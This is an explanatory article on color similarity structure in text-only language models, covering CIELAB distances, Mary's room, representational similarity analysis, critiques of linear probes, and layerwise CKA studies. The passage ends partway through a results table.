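# Color similarity structure in language models trained only on text

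## Color spaces, word representations and Mary's black-and-white room

A language model is a computer program that learns to predict words from large amounts of written text. It represents each word as a long list of numbers, and researchers can measure how close two lists are. The lists for "red" and "orange" tend to be closer than the lists for "red" and "blue", much as people find red and orange more alike. This pattern appears even in models trained only on text. In *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021) compared how three such models represent color words with a standard map of human color perception and found a partial match.

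Cognitive scientists care about the match because it bears on how much of perception is reflected in language. Philosophers care because of Mary, an imaginary scientist who knows every physical fact about color vision but has never seen a color. They have argued about her for more than forty years, and a text-only model is the closest thing anyone has built to a test of what someone could learn about color without seeing it. To follow either discussion, the reader needs a little color science and a rough idea of how a model stores a word.

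### Hue, lightness and saturation

The International Commission on Illumination (CIE, from its French name) sets the international standards for measuring light and color. Its vocabulary entry for *colour* describes perceived color by hue, brightness or lightness, and colorfulness or a related attribute such as saturation.

Hue is the attribute that words like "red" and "green" describe. In the CIE's *hue* entry, red, yellow, green and blue form a closed ring, and every other hue is a mixture of two neighbors. Orange is between red and yellow, and purple is between blue and red. Lightness is how bright an area looks compared with something white under the same light. Navy and sky blue differ mostly in lightness. Saturation is how colorful an area looks in proportion to its own brightness, so a brick is less saturated than a fire engine. A patch's surroundings and the state of the viewer's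 eyes also affect how it looks, so careful experiments fix the background and the lighting.

Psychologists ask people how alike two colors look overall, because these attributes do not settle it by themselves. Gösta Ekman published the classic data in 1954. According to R Documentation's *Ekman data set*, 31 people rated every pair among 14 colors, with wavelengths from 434 nanometers (violet) to 674 (red), on a scale from 0 (no similarity) to 4 (identical). Averaging the ratings gives one number for each of the 91 pairs.

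Multidimensional scaling turns such a table into a map. It starts by scattering 14 points on a plane, one per color. It then repeatedly compares the distances between the points with the dissimilarities in the table and shifts the points to reduce the mismatch, until no shift helps. With Ekman's ratings, the colors end up in wavelength order around an open ring. Violet and red are at opposite ends of the visible spectrum, but people judge them more similar to each other than either is to the colors in the middle, so the line of colors has to bend to bring its ends closer together.

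The same method also works for individuals. In *Spontaneous eye movements reflect the representational geometries of conceptual spaces*, participants rated pairs of 12 colors from 1 to 9, and scaling recovered a separate color wheel for each person. A larger set of colors that also varies in lightness needs a third dimension, and *Gromov–Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences between the color similarity structures* uses three-dimensional maps for its 93 colors. Scaling fixes only the distances, so rotating or flipping a map doesn't change how well it fits the ratings.

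### CIELAB and its distance formula

The number of pairs to rate grows quickly with the number of colors. The standard chart for color-naming studies has 330 samples, known as Munsell chips, which make 54,285 pairs. Most researchers therefore compute color differences from a formula, usually starting with a color space called CIELAB.

The CIE recommended CIELAB in 1976 to repair a fault in its older coordinates. Those coordinates, X, Y and Z, specify a light well enough to say whether it will match another light to an average eye. But equal distances between points in X, Y and Z do not correspond to equally visible differences, as CIE's *Colorimetry* (2007) explains. CIELAB bends the old space to make it more even. Its three coordinates are L for lightness, from 0 for black to 100 for white; a, which runs from green (negative) to red (positive); and b, which runs from blue (negative) to yellow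 (positive). CIE (2020) gives the definitions, here without the asterisks that the official symbols carry:

L = 116 f(Y/Yₙ) − 16

a = 500 [f(X/Xₙ) − f(Y/Yₙ)]

b = 200 [f(Y/Yₙ) − f(Z/Zₙ)]

Xₙ, Yₙ and Zₙ are the values for a reference white, and f is the cube root, except for very dark colors, where it is linear. The cube root mimics the way vision compresses light. A gray surface that reflects 18 percent of the light has an L of about 50, halfway up the scale.

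Pure screen red shows how the numbers come out. Web designers write it as the hex code #FF0000, meaning full red, no green, no blue. Its X, Y and Z are about 43, 21 and 2 percent of the values for standard daylight white, and the cube roots of those fractions are about 0.757, 0.597 and 0.261. So L is 116 × 0.597 − 16, or 53; a is 500 × 0.160, or 80; and b is 200 × 0.336, or 67. The same steps place orange and blue:

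| Color | Hex code | L | a | b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | #FF0000 | 53 | 80 | 67 |
| Orange | #FFA500 | 75 | 24 | 79 |
| Blue | #0000FF | 32 | 79 | −108 |

The CIE defines the difference between two colors as the ordinary straight-line distance between their points. Subtract the coordinates, square the three results, add them and take the square root:

distance = √[(L₁ − L₂)² + (a₁ − a₂)² + (b₁ − b₂)²]

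The distance from red to orange is √(22² + 56² + 12²), or about 61. The distance from red to blue is √(21² + 1² + 175²), or about 176. Orange and blue are about 200 apart.

Hue and colorfulness can also be calculated from these coordinates. *Can qualia be geometric?* explains that a color's distance from the gray axis, √(a² + b²), is its chroma, a measure of colorfulness, and its angle around that axis is its hue. Red is at about 40 degrees, orange at 73 and blue at 306, so the hues still form a ring around the gray axis in CIELAB.

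The distances 61 and 176 come from CIELAB, an engineering approximation that includes nobody's similarity ratings, so they shouldn't be treated as facts about what people see. The formulas in this family were built for industrial work such as checking a paint batch against a sample, where the differences are small. *Improving Perceptual Color Difference using Basic Color Terms* (2012) treats only distances of up to 7 units as "very similar" and reports that difference formulas fit human perception badly at medium and large distances. Even for small differences, Mirjalili and colleagues (2019) describe the plain distance's agreement with visual judgments as relatively poor in *A color-difference formula for evaluating color pairs with no separation*. Later formulas, of which CIEDE2000 is the best known, correct this distance with extra weights.

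Large distances have another problem, which reweighting the axes cannot fix. Stark, Turton and Bujack (2025), in *Diminishing Returns in Perceptual Color Space*, showed 755 people a color with another color on either side and asked which of the two differed more from the middle one. The colors came from two straight lines through CIELAB, one from green to pink and one from blue to orange. People got worse at the task as the differences grew, and in the models that best predicted their choices, a large difference was smaller than the sum of the small steps that make it up. The strength of this effect differed between the two lines, so a single correction curve will not fix it. Blue is farther from red than orange is, and it also looks more different to people, but the distances of 176 and 61 do not mean that it looks three times as different.

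Abdou and colleagues convert the distance d between two colors into a similarity of exp(−0.001 × d²). This similarity drops to about 0.02 when the colors are 61 units apart and is practically zero at 176, so all pairs beyond a certain distance count as about equally different.

The alternative is to go back to human ratings, which contain information that CIELAB leaves out. In *Perceptual Color Difference Modeling Using Machine Learning and Human Similarity Judgments*, Kadyrgali, Muratbekova and colleagues (2026) had seven observers rate each of 2,000 color pairs on a four-point scale, then tried to predict the ratings. Differences in red, green and blue screen values accounted for about 48 percent of the variation, while features based on graded color categories, the kind that correspond to color words, accounted for about 60 percent. Seven observers per pair is a small number, but the result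 suggests that people rate colors partly by how they would name them. If so, a language model could match human ratings better or worse than it matches CIELAB, so a score against one can't replace a score against the other.

### How a model comes to hold a vector for a word

A language model is trained to guess a missing word in a passage, a task that isn't specific to color. In BERT, which Google released in 2018, the missing word can be anywhere in the passage, while GPT-type models always guess the next word. For example, in "She painted the door ___", "red", "blue" and "yesterday" are all reasonable guesses, but "seventeen" is not.

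To do arithmetic on words, the model first splits the text into tokens, which are whole words or, for rarer words, pieces of them. A table assigns each token a vector, an ordered list of numbers. The larger version of BERT uses 1,024 numbers per token. These numbers are random before training. After each guess, the training procedure compares the model's probabilities with the word that was in the gap and slightly adjusts every number in the model in the direction that would have improved the guess. Over billions of words, tokens that fit the same gaps develop similar vectors, because what the model learns about one also applies to the others.

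After the lookup table, the model passes the vectors through a stack of layers, 24 in large BERT. Each layer computes a new vector for every token from the previous layer's vectors for the whole passage. "Red" enters with the same vector in "the red skirt" and in "red tape", but a few layers later the two vectors differ. A word therefore has a separate representation at each layer for each sentence it appears in.

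Researchers must therefore choose which vector to treat as the model's representation of "red". Abdou and colleagues took one vector per color term from each layer. They either gave the model the word alone or put it in many sentences and averaged the resulting vectors. Some sentences came from the web and others from fixed templates such as "the skirt is red". When the model split a color term into pieces, they averaged the vectors for the pieces. These choices can matter because color words rarely appear alone in training text, so the vector for an isolated word may not be typical of how the model handles that word in use.

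The distance between two vectors could be the straight-line distance, as in CIELAB, but with 1,024 squared differences instead of three. More often, researchers compare the pattern of the numbers and ignore their overall size. They usually use the cosine of the angle between the vectors or the correlation coefficient, which is the cosine after subtracting from each vector its own average. Abdou and colleagues used the correlation. For example, the four-number vectors (1, 2, 3, 6) and (2, 4, 6, 12) have a correlation of 1, because the second is the first doubled, while (1, 2, 3, 6) and (6, 3, 2, 1) have a correlation of about −0.86. Subtracting the correlation from 1 gives a distance, which is 0 for the first pair and about 1.86 for the second.

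No single number among the 1,024 has to represent redness or lightness, and there is no reason to expect the model's axes to line up with L, a and b. Researchers can get around this by comparing distances between colors. A *color similarity structure* is the full pattern of which colors are more or less alike, written as a table of the distances between every pair. Ekman's ratings give one, CIELAB gives another, and a layer of a language model gives a third. With 18 color words, each table has 153 pairs, and researchers can measure how consistently the pairs that are close in one table are also close in another.

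A model must have been trained only on text for any of this to be evidence about what can be learned from text, so each model has to be checked. BERT was trained only on text. Many of today's leading systems were also trained on images, and their answers to typed questions about color may depend partly on those images. A model's behavior is a poor guide to whether it was trained on images. Chalmers (2024) notes in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?* that GPT-4 came in a text version and a version that also handled images, and that the two usually scored the same or nearly the same on standardized exams. The evidence has to come from the developer's description of the training data. Even text-only training data contains information about color, since web text is full of hex codes, paint catalogs and pages on optics.

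### Mary, and the questions her case raises

The philosopher Frank Jackson introduced the thought experiment about Mary in 1982 and defended its argument again in 1986. Mary is a brilliant scientist who has had to study the world from a black-and-white room through a black-and-white television monitor. She specializes in the neurophysiology of vision and learns all the physical information about what happens when people look at a tomato or the sky and call it "red" or "blue". Then she leaves the room or gets a color monitor. Jackson thought it obvious that she would learn something about what seeing color is like. He concluded that, since she already had all the physical information, there is more to know than that, and physicalism, the view that everything is physical, is false. Most people share the intuition behind the argument, if not its conclusion. In a 2022 survey cited in the Stanford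 Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Qualia: The Knowledge Argument*, 82 percent of respondents said that Mary would not know what it is like to see red while in her room.

"Physical" is a very broad term in this argument. It covers nerve cells, wavelengths and, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, the results of psychological experiments on perception, provided one can state them without words for how experiences feel. Mary therefore has Ekman's table, the CIELAB formulas and every set of similarity ratings ever collected, and she can work out on paper that red is nearer to orange than to blue.

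Daniel Dennett replied in 1991 with a different ending. Mary's captors try to trick her by showing her a bright blue banana as her first colored object, and she notices at once that it is the wrong color. Dennett thought people find Jackson's ending obvious only because they fail to imagine how much someone with *all* the physical information would know.

Almost everyone agrees that Mary has a great deal of *structural knowledge* in the room, meaning knowledge of how items are related to one another rather than of what each item is like in itself. For example, she can know that red is closer to orange than to blue, and that hues form a ring. The philosopher Torin Alter defines structural information more strictly, as information that can be fully expressed in logical, mathematical and law-like terms, perhaps with spatial and temporal terms added. A table of distances between colors, with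 the color names removed, would meet this definition. Structural knowledge is usually contrasted with *acquaintance*, the direct awareness of an experience that comes from having it.

Chalmers connects the distinction to machines. He argues that a being that can think and use language but has no senses could have the concept of red in the way Mary does before her release. It could borrow the word's meaning from speakers who see, or grasp red by its place in a mathematical structure, but it would lack the full concept that comes with color vision. He does not claim that language models are such beings, or that they think at all.

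It is not obvious that anyone could learn how colors resemble one another without seeing them. People ordinarily learn these similarities by looking, and the philosopher Janet Levin pointed out in 1986 that being shown an unfamiliar color teaches a person how it resembles other colors. Michael Tye answered that this need not be the only way to learn such facts. Mary would learn them from a complete science of vision, which nobody has, whereas a language model would have to learn them from ordinary writing, nearly all of it by people who can see and who were mostly not trying to describe the geometry of color.

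The empirical question is how much of the similarity structure of color a model can get from text. The philosophical question is whether that structure is what Dennett credits Mary with knowing when he has her reject the blue banana, or whether she needs another kind of knowledge to catch the trick.

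## Comparing models' color words with perceptual color space

In 2021, Abdou and colleagues made the first thorough comparison between language models' color similarities and those in CIELAB. Their rank correlations were about 0.25, while a linear mapping from word vectors to colors scored about 0.75. The rank correlations are better evidence, because the mapping's score depends heavily on how people named the color samples, and random vectors could probably have scored close to 0.75.

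### Chips, words and sentences

Researchers need to know which colors people call "maroon" to give the word a position in CIELAB. Abdou and colleagues took these naming data from the Color Lexicon of American English, which Delwin Lindsey and Angela Brown published in 2014. Fifty-one speakers named each of the 330 Munsell chips with a single word of their own choosing. *Delving Deeper Into Color Space* explains that 320 of these chips cover 40 hues at 8 levels of lightness, and the other 10 run from black through gray to white. Each colored chip is as saturated as possible for its hue and lightness, so the chart leaves out muted colors.

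The speakers used 122 words, including "puke", "dew" and "seafoam". Abdou and colleagues dropped every word that occurred fewer than 100 times, which left 18, among them "red", "blue", "pink", "turquoise" and "maroon". They placed each word at the average CIELAB position of the chips that speakers had called by that name. The naming data look dependable, because people in a later online experiment divided the chips among color names in much the same way. *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities* compares the two sets of freely chosen names and reports an agreement of 0.75, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

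The language models were the large versions of BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA. BERT and RoBERTa learn by filling in missing words, and ELECTRA learns by spotting words that another program has swapped in. For comparison, Abdou and colleagues included two simpler methods. One is a table of word counts that records how much more often than chance a color word occurs near every other word in a large collection of web pages. They made three versions of the table, looking one, two or three words away from the color word. The other is fastText, a 2017 method that gives each word a single fixed vector. Neither method has layers or adjusts a word's vector to its sentence, so if they match CIELAB as well as BERT does, the match doesn't depend on anything special about large language models.

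The sentences around a color word can distort the comparison. Web sentences with "olive" are often about food, while few with "maroon" are. Abdou and colleagues therefore used controlled sentences as well as single words and random web sentences. They made the controlled sentences by combining three frames, such as "i have a red skirt", with 18 objects that come in many colors. Every color word went into the same 54 sentences, so differences between the vectors had to come from the color words.

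### How representational similarity analysis works

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) comes from neuroscience, where it might be used to compare a brain with a computer program. Researchers check whether two tables of similarities, one for the word vectors and one for the colors, rank the pairs in the same order. The method never matches a vector directly to a color.

Red, orange and blue are enough to show how this works. In CIELAB, red and orange are 61 units apart, red and blue 176, and orange and blue 200. Suppose a model's vectors correlate at 0.8 for red and orange, 0.6 for orange and blue, and 0.5 for red and blue. Both tables have red and orange as the closest pair, but they disagree about whether red or orange is closer to blue. There are three ways to compare one pair with another, and the tables agree on two of them. Kendall's tau is the number of agreements minus the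 number of disagreements, divided by the total:

tau = (2 − 1) / 3 = 0.33

Tau is 1 when the orders are identical, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. Eighteen words form 153 pairs, which gives 11,628 comparisons between one pair and another. A tau of 0.25 means that the tables agree on 62.5 percent of these comparisons, rather than the 50 percent expected from unrelated tables.

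Abdou and colleagues calculated color similarity as exp(−0.001 × d²), where d is a reweighted version of the CIELAB distance known as CMC. This formula flattens out at large distances, but the flattening does not affect this test, because tau depends only on the order of the pairs and a larger distance always gives a smaller similarity. Comparisons between large distances, which CIELAB measures badly, therefore count as much as any others.

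RSA's advantage is that it has no weights that could be adjusted to make the tables agree, so a high tau has to come from the vectors themselves.

### A modest match

The scores from Abdou and colleagues for each model's best layer are below, with the average over all layers in parentheses.

| How the model received the word | BERT | RoBERTa | ELECTRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 0.16 (0.01) | 0.33 (0.02) | 0.13 (0.01) |
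| In random web sentences | 0.26 (0.20) | 0.20 (0.14) | 0.25 (0.19) |
| In controlled sentences | 0.24 (0.19) | 0.19 (0.14) | 0.23 (0.16) |

The scores for words alone are the least reliable. RoBERTa's 0.33 is the highest in the table, but it comes from one layer out of about two dozen, and the average across layers is 0.02. BERT's 0.16 is about what the best of that many layers would reach if their scores varied randomly around zero. Abdou and colleagues were not surprised by these results, since color words probably never appeared by themselves in the models' training data.

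When color words appear in sentences, their representations in most layers match CIELAB to some degree. To check that this wasn't an accident of the method, Abdou and colleagues shuffled the 18 color positions among the words and ran the analysis again. None of the shuffled correlations was significant. So a model trained only on text contains some of the similarity structure of color.

FastText scored 0.23, which is 0.03 below BERT's best layer but above the average BERT layer. Comparing fastText with the best layer favors BERT, because it uses the highest of several BERT scores and fastText has only one. The word counts scored lower, at 0.14, 0.11 and 0.17 for the three window sizes, and only the 0.17 was significantly different from zero. Abdou and colleagues write that BERT captures color structure markedly better than simple models do, which is fair for the word counts but hard to defend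 for fastText. With only 18 words, a score of 0.14 was indistinguishable from zero, so gaps of a few hundredths between methods mean very little.

The match is also coarse. Violet has one of the highest scores of any single word, and its nearest neighbors in both BERT and CIELAB include purple, lavender, pink and orange, while the farthest words include aqua, olive, black and gray. Within such a cluster, however, Abdou and colleagues found that the relative distances between colors did not consistently match.

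The scores are probably low partly because a color word's vector reflects more than color. "Orange", "olive" and "lavender" also name plants, and "red" and "blue" come up in politics. All of these differences affect RSA, so tau could be low even if a model's vectors contained precise information about color somewhere.

Larger models matched CIELAB better than smaller ones, as one would expect if the structure is in the text and larger models extract more of it. Early models trained on both images and text did no better than text-only models. This is mildly surprising, but these were the first models of their kind, so the result is weak evidence about what images can add.

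CIELAB may also be the wrong standard for part of the match, since it leaves out graded color categories. In *Beyond Color Geometry*, Igali and Shamoi (2026) tested image models by correlating each model's table with one built from graded color names, then controlling for CIELAB distance. The best model's correlation fell from 0.67 to 0.47, which means that much of the agreement with human categories was separate from distance. The same calculation would be worth doing for language models, which learn about color from names.

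### The linear mapping and its weakness

A linear mapping avoids RSA's main drawback because it can use only the part of a vector that relates to color. It multiplies each of the 1,024 numbers in BERT's vector by a fitted weight and adds up the results to predict L, then does the same with other weights for a and b. Abdou and colleagues fitted the weights on five sixths of the chips, predicted the coordinates of the remaining sixth, and repeated this until they had tested every chip. They penalized large weights to discourage overfitting and tried many penalty strengths.

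A mapping with thousands of weights might succeed by memorizing, so Abdou and colleagues ran a control in which they randomly swapped the CIELAB coordinates among the chips and fitted the mapping again. *Selectivity* is the proportion of the variation in color that the real mapping explains minus the proportion the swapped one explains. The best layers of the three models had selectivities between 0.74 and 0.78. Abdou and colleagues concluded that the information about color was in the word vectors and that the mapping had not memorized it.

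A language model has vectors for words but none for chips, so Abdou and colleagues gave each chip an average of the word vectors, weighted by how many of the 51 speakers had used each word for it. If three quarters of the speakers called a chip green and the rest called it blue, its vector was three quarters "green" and one quarter "blue". The problem is that the speakers chose those words by looking at the chips, so the weights already contain information about where each chip lies in color space.

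A small example shows how far this information can go. Let the vector for "green" be (3, 1) and the vector for "blue" be (1, 2), two pairs of numbers chosen at random. Suppose that on CIELAB's blue-yellow axis, typical greens are at 40 and typical blues at −40. The weights 24 and −32 then give the right answer for both words:

green: 24 × 3 − 32 × 1 = 40

blue: 24 × 1 − 32 × 2 = −40

The chip that three quarters of the speakers called green has the vector (2.5, 1.25), and the same weights place it at 60 − 40 = 20. That is three quarters of the way from blue to green, which is reasonable for a bluish green. The mapping was not fitted to this chip, and the vectors contain no information about color.

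The general case works the same way. Write w₁ to w₁₈ for the word vectors and p₁ to p₁₈ for the proportions of speakers who used each word for a certain chip. The chip's vector is

x = p₁w₁ + p₂w₂ + … + p₁₈w₁₈

A linear mapping M can be applied to each part of a sum separately, so its prediction for the chip is

M(x) = p₁M(w₁) + p₂M(w₂) + … + p₁₈M(w₁₈)

Now pick any 18 points in CIELAB, c₁ to c₁₈. As long as no word vector is a weighted sum of the others, some mapping sends w₁ to c₁, w₂ to c₂ and so on, because there are 1,024 weights for each coordinate and only 18 conditions to meet. Random vectors of this length practically always qualify. The prediction becomes

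M(x) = p₁c₁ + p₂c₂ + … + p₁₈c₁₈

The word vectors no longer affect the prediction of a chip's color, which now depends only on the names people gave the chip. The prediction would be just as good if someone swapped the vectors for "red" and "turquoise" or replaced all 18 with noise.

The control doesn't rule out that random word vectors would also score well. It swaps the coordinates among the chips, which breaks the link between names and colors, so the control mapping would fail with any word vectors. Testing on new chips doesn't rule it out either, because they have the same 18 names. The penalty on large weights affects some mappings more than others, so random vectors may not score exactly the same as the real ones, but they should still do well.

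This argument follows from the method, and the results of Abdou and colleagues fit it. When BERT received each word alone, the average layer had a tau of 0.01, which means no match with CIELAB, but a selectivity of 0.73. The two-word-window counts had no significant match either, and their selectivity was 0.70. The other baselines reached 0.71 and 0.72. Selectivity is almost the same for vectors with no measurable color structure as for those with the most. The language models' small lead over the baselines, at most 0.08, may reflect something real about color, but it can't support the claim that a model's vectors explain three quarters of color space.

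Two other findings look different in this light. Abdou and colleagues report that about 10 of a model's dimensions were enough to predict some 40 percent of the variation in color, and 30 to 40 dimensions enough for 70 percent, which they take as a sign that color occupies a small part of the model. But 18 suitable dimensions are always enough to send 18 word vectors anywhere. They also found that the mapping did worst on green and blue chips. Igali and Shamoi point out that green covers much more of color space than yellow does. Chips that everyone calls green all have the same vector and get the same prediction, however different they look, so broad categories should do badly whatever the model has learned. (RSA also favored warm colors, and this objection doesn't touch that result.)

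Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) show more generally, in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, that a linear readout can recover almost any smooth quantity from a large enough set of random features. In their simulation, an untrained network with about 100 features did as well as a trained one. They recommend also predicting the features from the quantity, to measure how much of the features' variation it explains. The quantity explained 99 percent of the variation in the trained network and about 20 percent in the untrained one. Their experiments on real networks used vision models and did not test color words.

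*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 study that found apparent responses to emotional photographs in the brain scan of a dead fish. It reports that a simple classifier could tell positive from negative film reviews better than chance using a version of BERT with random weights. It proposes running every analysis on both the trained network and a randomized copy, and counting only the difference between the results. For color, an even better test would be to fit the mapping on some words and use it to predict the colors of others, but 18 words are too few to do this well.

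### Color maps from pixels and from text

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue that neural networks trained on different kinds of data are converging on the same model of the world. Color was their test case: if they are right, a map of color learned from text should look like one learned from images. They avoided linear regression for color because, they said, it distorts distances and easily overfits 20 items.

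They built the image map without a neural network. From CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, they sampled 300,000 pairs of pixels no more than 4 pixels apart. They sorted the pixel colors into bins and treated each bin as a bare label, so that the computer had no information about which bins were similar. For every two bins A and B they then calculated the *pointwise mutual information*:

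PMI(A, B) = log [ p(A, B) / (p(A) × p(B)) ]

Here p(A, B) is how often the two colors occur near each other, and p(A) × p(B) is how often they would by chance. Two shades of sky blue have a high score because a patch of sky contains both. Huh and colleagues treated a high score as a short distance and used multidimensional scaling to turn the distances into a three-dimensional map.

The text maps came from RoBERTa and from SimCSE, a version of RoBERTa trained further to tell sentences apart. Huh and colleagues used the same naming data and the same cutoff of 100 uses as the 2021 study, but got 20 words instead of 18. They mention this difference but don't explain it. They put each word into three plain sentences, such as "This color is red", and left out objects like skirts and fans, which may have typical colors. They measured the distances between the vectors and scaled them in the same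 way.

To compare the maps with CIELAB, the researchers allowed only rotation, shifting, resizing and flipping. None of these operations changes a map's shape, so any resemblance to CIELAB must already be there. The fit has seven adjustable numbers and the option to flip the map, while the linear mapping from BERT has 3,072 weights. All three maps roughly resembled CIELAB.

The likeness between the image map and the text maps is good evidence that the structure can come from more than one source, because they have no data in common. Huh and colleagues show the maps side by side but give no similarity score, so it is unclear how close the likeness is. They also summarize the 2021 result too strongly, writing that color distances in language models "closely mirror human perception" when the tau was 0.26.

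### Longer and stranger descriptions

Eighteen common color words are an easy case, and people describe colors in many other ways. In *Perceptual Structure in the Absence of Grounding for LLMs*, Loyola, Marrese-Taylor and Hoyos-Idobro (2023) collected 953,522 English descriptions of up to five words, each paired with its color, from a website where anyone can name a color. The descriptions range from the fairly plain "red pine brown" to "funeral roses" and "mathematically perfect purple".

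They scored every description for subjectivity with an automatic tool, and for concreteness with a published list of word ratings. On the 1-to-5 concreteness scale, "red pine brown" gets 4.3 and "mysterious skyscape" gets 1.9. They then measured how well the vectors from BERT, RoBERTa and another text model, T5, matched the colors. Besides RSA and a linear mapping, they used unsupervised alignment, which pairs descriptions with colors by comparing the distances within each set, without information about which description belongs to which color.

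The match was low overall and fell further as the descriptions became more subjective. FastText was again competitive with the larger models. Loyola and colleagues conclude that text is enough for plain color names, but that a model may need some contact with the world beyond text to handle more subjective descriptions.

That conclusion needs a comparison with people, because sighted readers couldn't match many of these names to colors either. Someone who reads "mysterious skyscape" on a list can't tell whether the person who wrote it was looking at violet, gray or dark green. If people recover the colors no better than the models do, the problem is in the descriptions. The falling scores show that text-only models don't reproduce the link between unusual names and colors, but not that sight would enable them to.

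Loyola and colleagues also separated the descriptions that contain a color word, about 390,000 of them, from those that don't. With BERT, the linear mapping scored 0.401 for the first group and 0.381 for the second. The scores are close, so the vectors for descriptions like "banana" or "wet earth" apparently help to predict a color even without a word like "green". The weakness of linear mappings applies here too, though less strongly. "Green" occurs 56,542 times in the collection, and common nouns also recur, so the mapping can learn their colors from the website as long as the model gives different words distinguishable vectors.

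The color word matters far more when the measure has no fitted weights. In *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models*, Loyola, Marrese-Taylor and Hoyos-Idrobo (2026) found that everyday descriptions with a basic color term matched CIELAB three to four times as well as those without one.

In a last experiment, Loyola and colleagues left out the colors and had the models compare descriptions. They gave BERT, RoBERTa and T5 several solved examples, such as "rotten meat red is darker than ripe red pepper", followed by one whose comparative the models had to fill in from 81 options. With ten or more examples in the prompt, the models often ranked the right comparative first, and they did about as well on subjective descriptions as on plain ones. Loyola and colleagues suggest that the models have learned relations between colors that they cannot translate into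 positions in color space. Alternatively, "lighter" and "darker" may be correct so often that a model can do well by favoring them, whatever the descriptions are.

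## Where in the network color geometry appears

A score for a model's best layer, or an average over its layers, doesn't show where in the network the color structure is. Two studies from 2026 measured every layer of several open-weight models. Both found that the models' representations match color similarity less well in the last layers than in earlier ones. Their results differ for the first layers. In one study the match builds up gradually, while in the other it is usually strongest before the network has done any real processing. Most of that difference probably comes from the inputs the researchers used and which vectors they read out.

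### A color circle from hex codes

In *Geometry of Human Perceptual Domains Emerges Transiently in LLM Representations*, Singh and Chopra (2026) gave four models a short prompt ending in a hex code, such as #9B081A for a dark red. The models were Llama-3-8B, Llama-3.2-3B, Gemma-7B and Qwen-3-4B ("8B" means eight billion adjustable numbers). At each layer, they took the last token's vector for each color and computed the cosine distance between every pair. They then mapped the colors using multidimensional scaling, the method that turned Ekman's ratings into a ring, and compared the result with a map of human similarity ratings.

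Scaling looks for points y on a plane that make the following quantity, called the stress, as small as possible:

stress = Σ (dᵢⱼ − |yᵢ − yⱼ|)²

Here dᵢⱼ is the distance between colors i and j in the model, |yᵢ − yⱼ| is the distance between their points on the map, and the sum runs over all pairs. The stress is zero if the map reproduces every distance, but often no flat map can. For example, four items that are all 1 apart fit in three dimensions, as the corners of a triangular pyramid. On a plane, the best arrangement is a square with sides of 0.85 and diagonals of 1.21, which has a stress of 0.17.

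The corners of that square lie on a circle, although the four items have no circular order. A round map is therefore weak evidence of a color wheel unless the colors are also in the right order around it. Singh and Chopra used two scores that depend on the order. One is RSA, here a rank correlation between the model's color distances and people's. The other comes from Procrustes analysis, which rotates the model's map to best fit the human one and measures the remaining gap. Even two random maps overlap a little after the best rotation, so a Procrustes score slightly above zero isn't evidence that the maps match.

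At Llama-3-8B's best layer, the map of colors is a clear circle that closely resembles the human color wheel. In both Llama models and Gemma, the match to the wheel is weak in the first layers, peaks in the early-to-middle layers and then declines. Qwen's match recovers briefly in the deeper layers before declining again. Singh and Chopra publish the scores as curves without a table, so the finding is the shape of the rise and fall rather than exact scores.

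The rise comes partly from the method. A model splits a hex code into several tokens, and the last token is only the end of the code. In #9B081A, 9B gives the amount of red, 08 the green and 1A the blue. At layer 0, the lookup table, the last token's vector can't reflect how much red the color contains, because that information is in earlier tokens. The next layers have to combine the information from these tokens, so the rise shows the model assembling a color from its parts. Something similar should happen with anything spelled out over several tokens. The code also states the color's composition in numbers, so a model might calculate some of the circle rather than learn it from what people write about colors.

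### How centered kernel alignment works

In their 2026 study of multilingual models, Loyola and colleagues used words instead. They took 8,521 descriptions in ten languages from a color-naming study, mostly plain ones like "dark green". They added 21,364 names in six languages from a website where users invent color names, such as the Spanish for "wet earth", and a set of 122 Munsell chips. Five of their six models were text-only, and the sixth, PaliGemma 2, also learned from images. At each layer, they averaged the vectors of all the tokens in each description.

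Their main measure is centered kernel alignment (CKA), which compares two tables of similarities in three steps. The first step turns every distance d into a similarity:

K(i, j) = exp(−d(i, j)² / 2σ²)

Loyola and colleagues set σ to the median distance in the table. An item's similarity to itself is then 1, a pair at the median distance gets 0.61, and very distant pairs get close to 0. The second step is centering: subtract from each entry the average of its row and the average of its column, then add the average of the whole table. After this, a positive entry marks a pair that is more alike than those two items usually are to others. The last step multiplies the two centered tables, K and L, entry by entry, adds up the products and divides by the tables' overall size:

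CKA = Σ K(i, j) L(i, j) / √(Σ K(i, j)² × Σ L(i, j)²)

This is the cosine between the two tables, each treated as one long list of numbers. It is 1 when the patterns are identical, and rotating or resizing either space doesn't change it.

Unlike Kendall's tau, CKA counts each item's similarity to itself, which is perfect in both tables. When there are few items, this guaranteed agreement makes up a large part of the score. In the earlier example with red, orange and blue, tau was 0.33, while CKA for the same two tables is 0.94. If "orange" and "blue" trade places in the model's table, so that red is closest to blue, tau drops to −0.33, but CKA only drops to 0.40.

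*Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) gives a formula for the size of this effect in the simplest form of CKA. If noise in many dimensions overwhelms one of the two representations, CKA is at most about √(k/n), where k is the number of dimensions in the other representation and n is the number of items. For the three dimensions of CIELAB, that is 0.16 with 122 colors and 0.03 with 4,677. The exponential in the first step acts like a few extra dimensions, so with 122 colors CKA could plausibly reach 0.2 from pure noise. The paper itself uses the formula to show that enough irrelevant noise can lower CKA to the same level even when the two representations have identical underlying structure.

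### A match that starts at the word vectors

The Munsell chips matched CIELAB better than the descriptions did, and Loyola and colleagues suspected this was because there were so few chips. When they repeated the analysis on five random samples of 122 English descriptions, much of the difference disappeared. The table gives the averages over those samples and the peak scores for English descriptions with and without a basic color term.

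| Model | Peak CKA, 122 descriptions | Layer of the peak | Last-layer CKA, 122 descriptions | Peak with a basic term | Peak without one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.26 | 1 | 0.09 | 0.41 | 0.10 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.25 | 4.4 on average | 0.17 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.24 | 0 | 0.14 | 0.36 | 0.09 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.24 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.37 | 0.09 |
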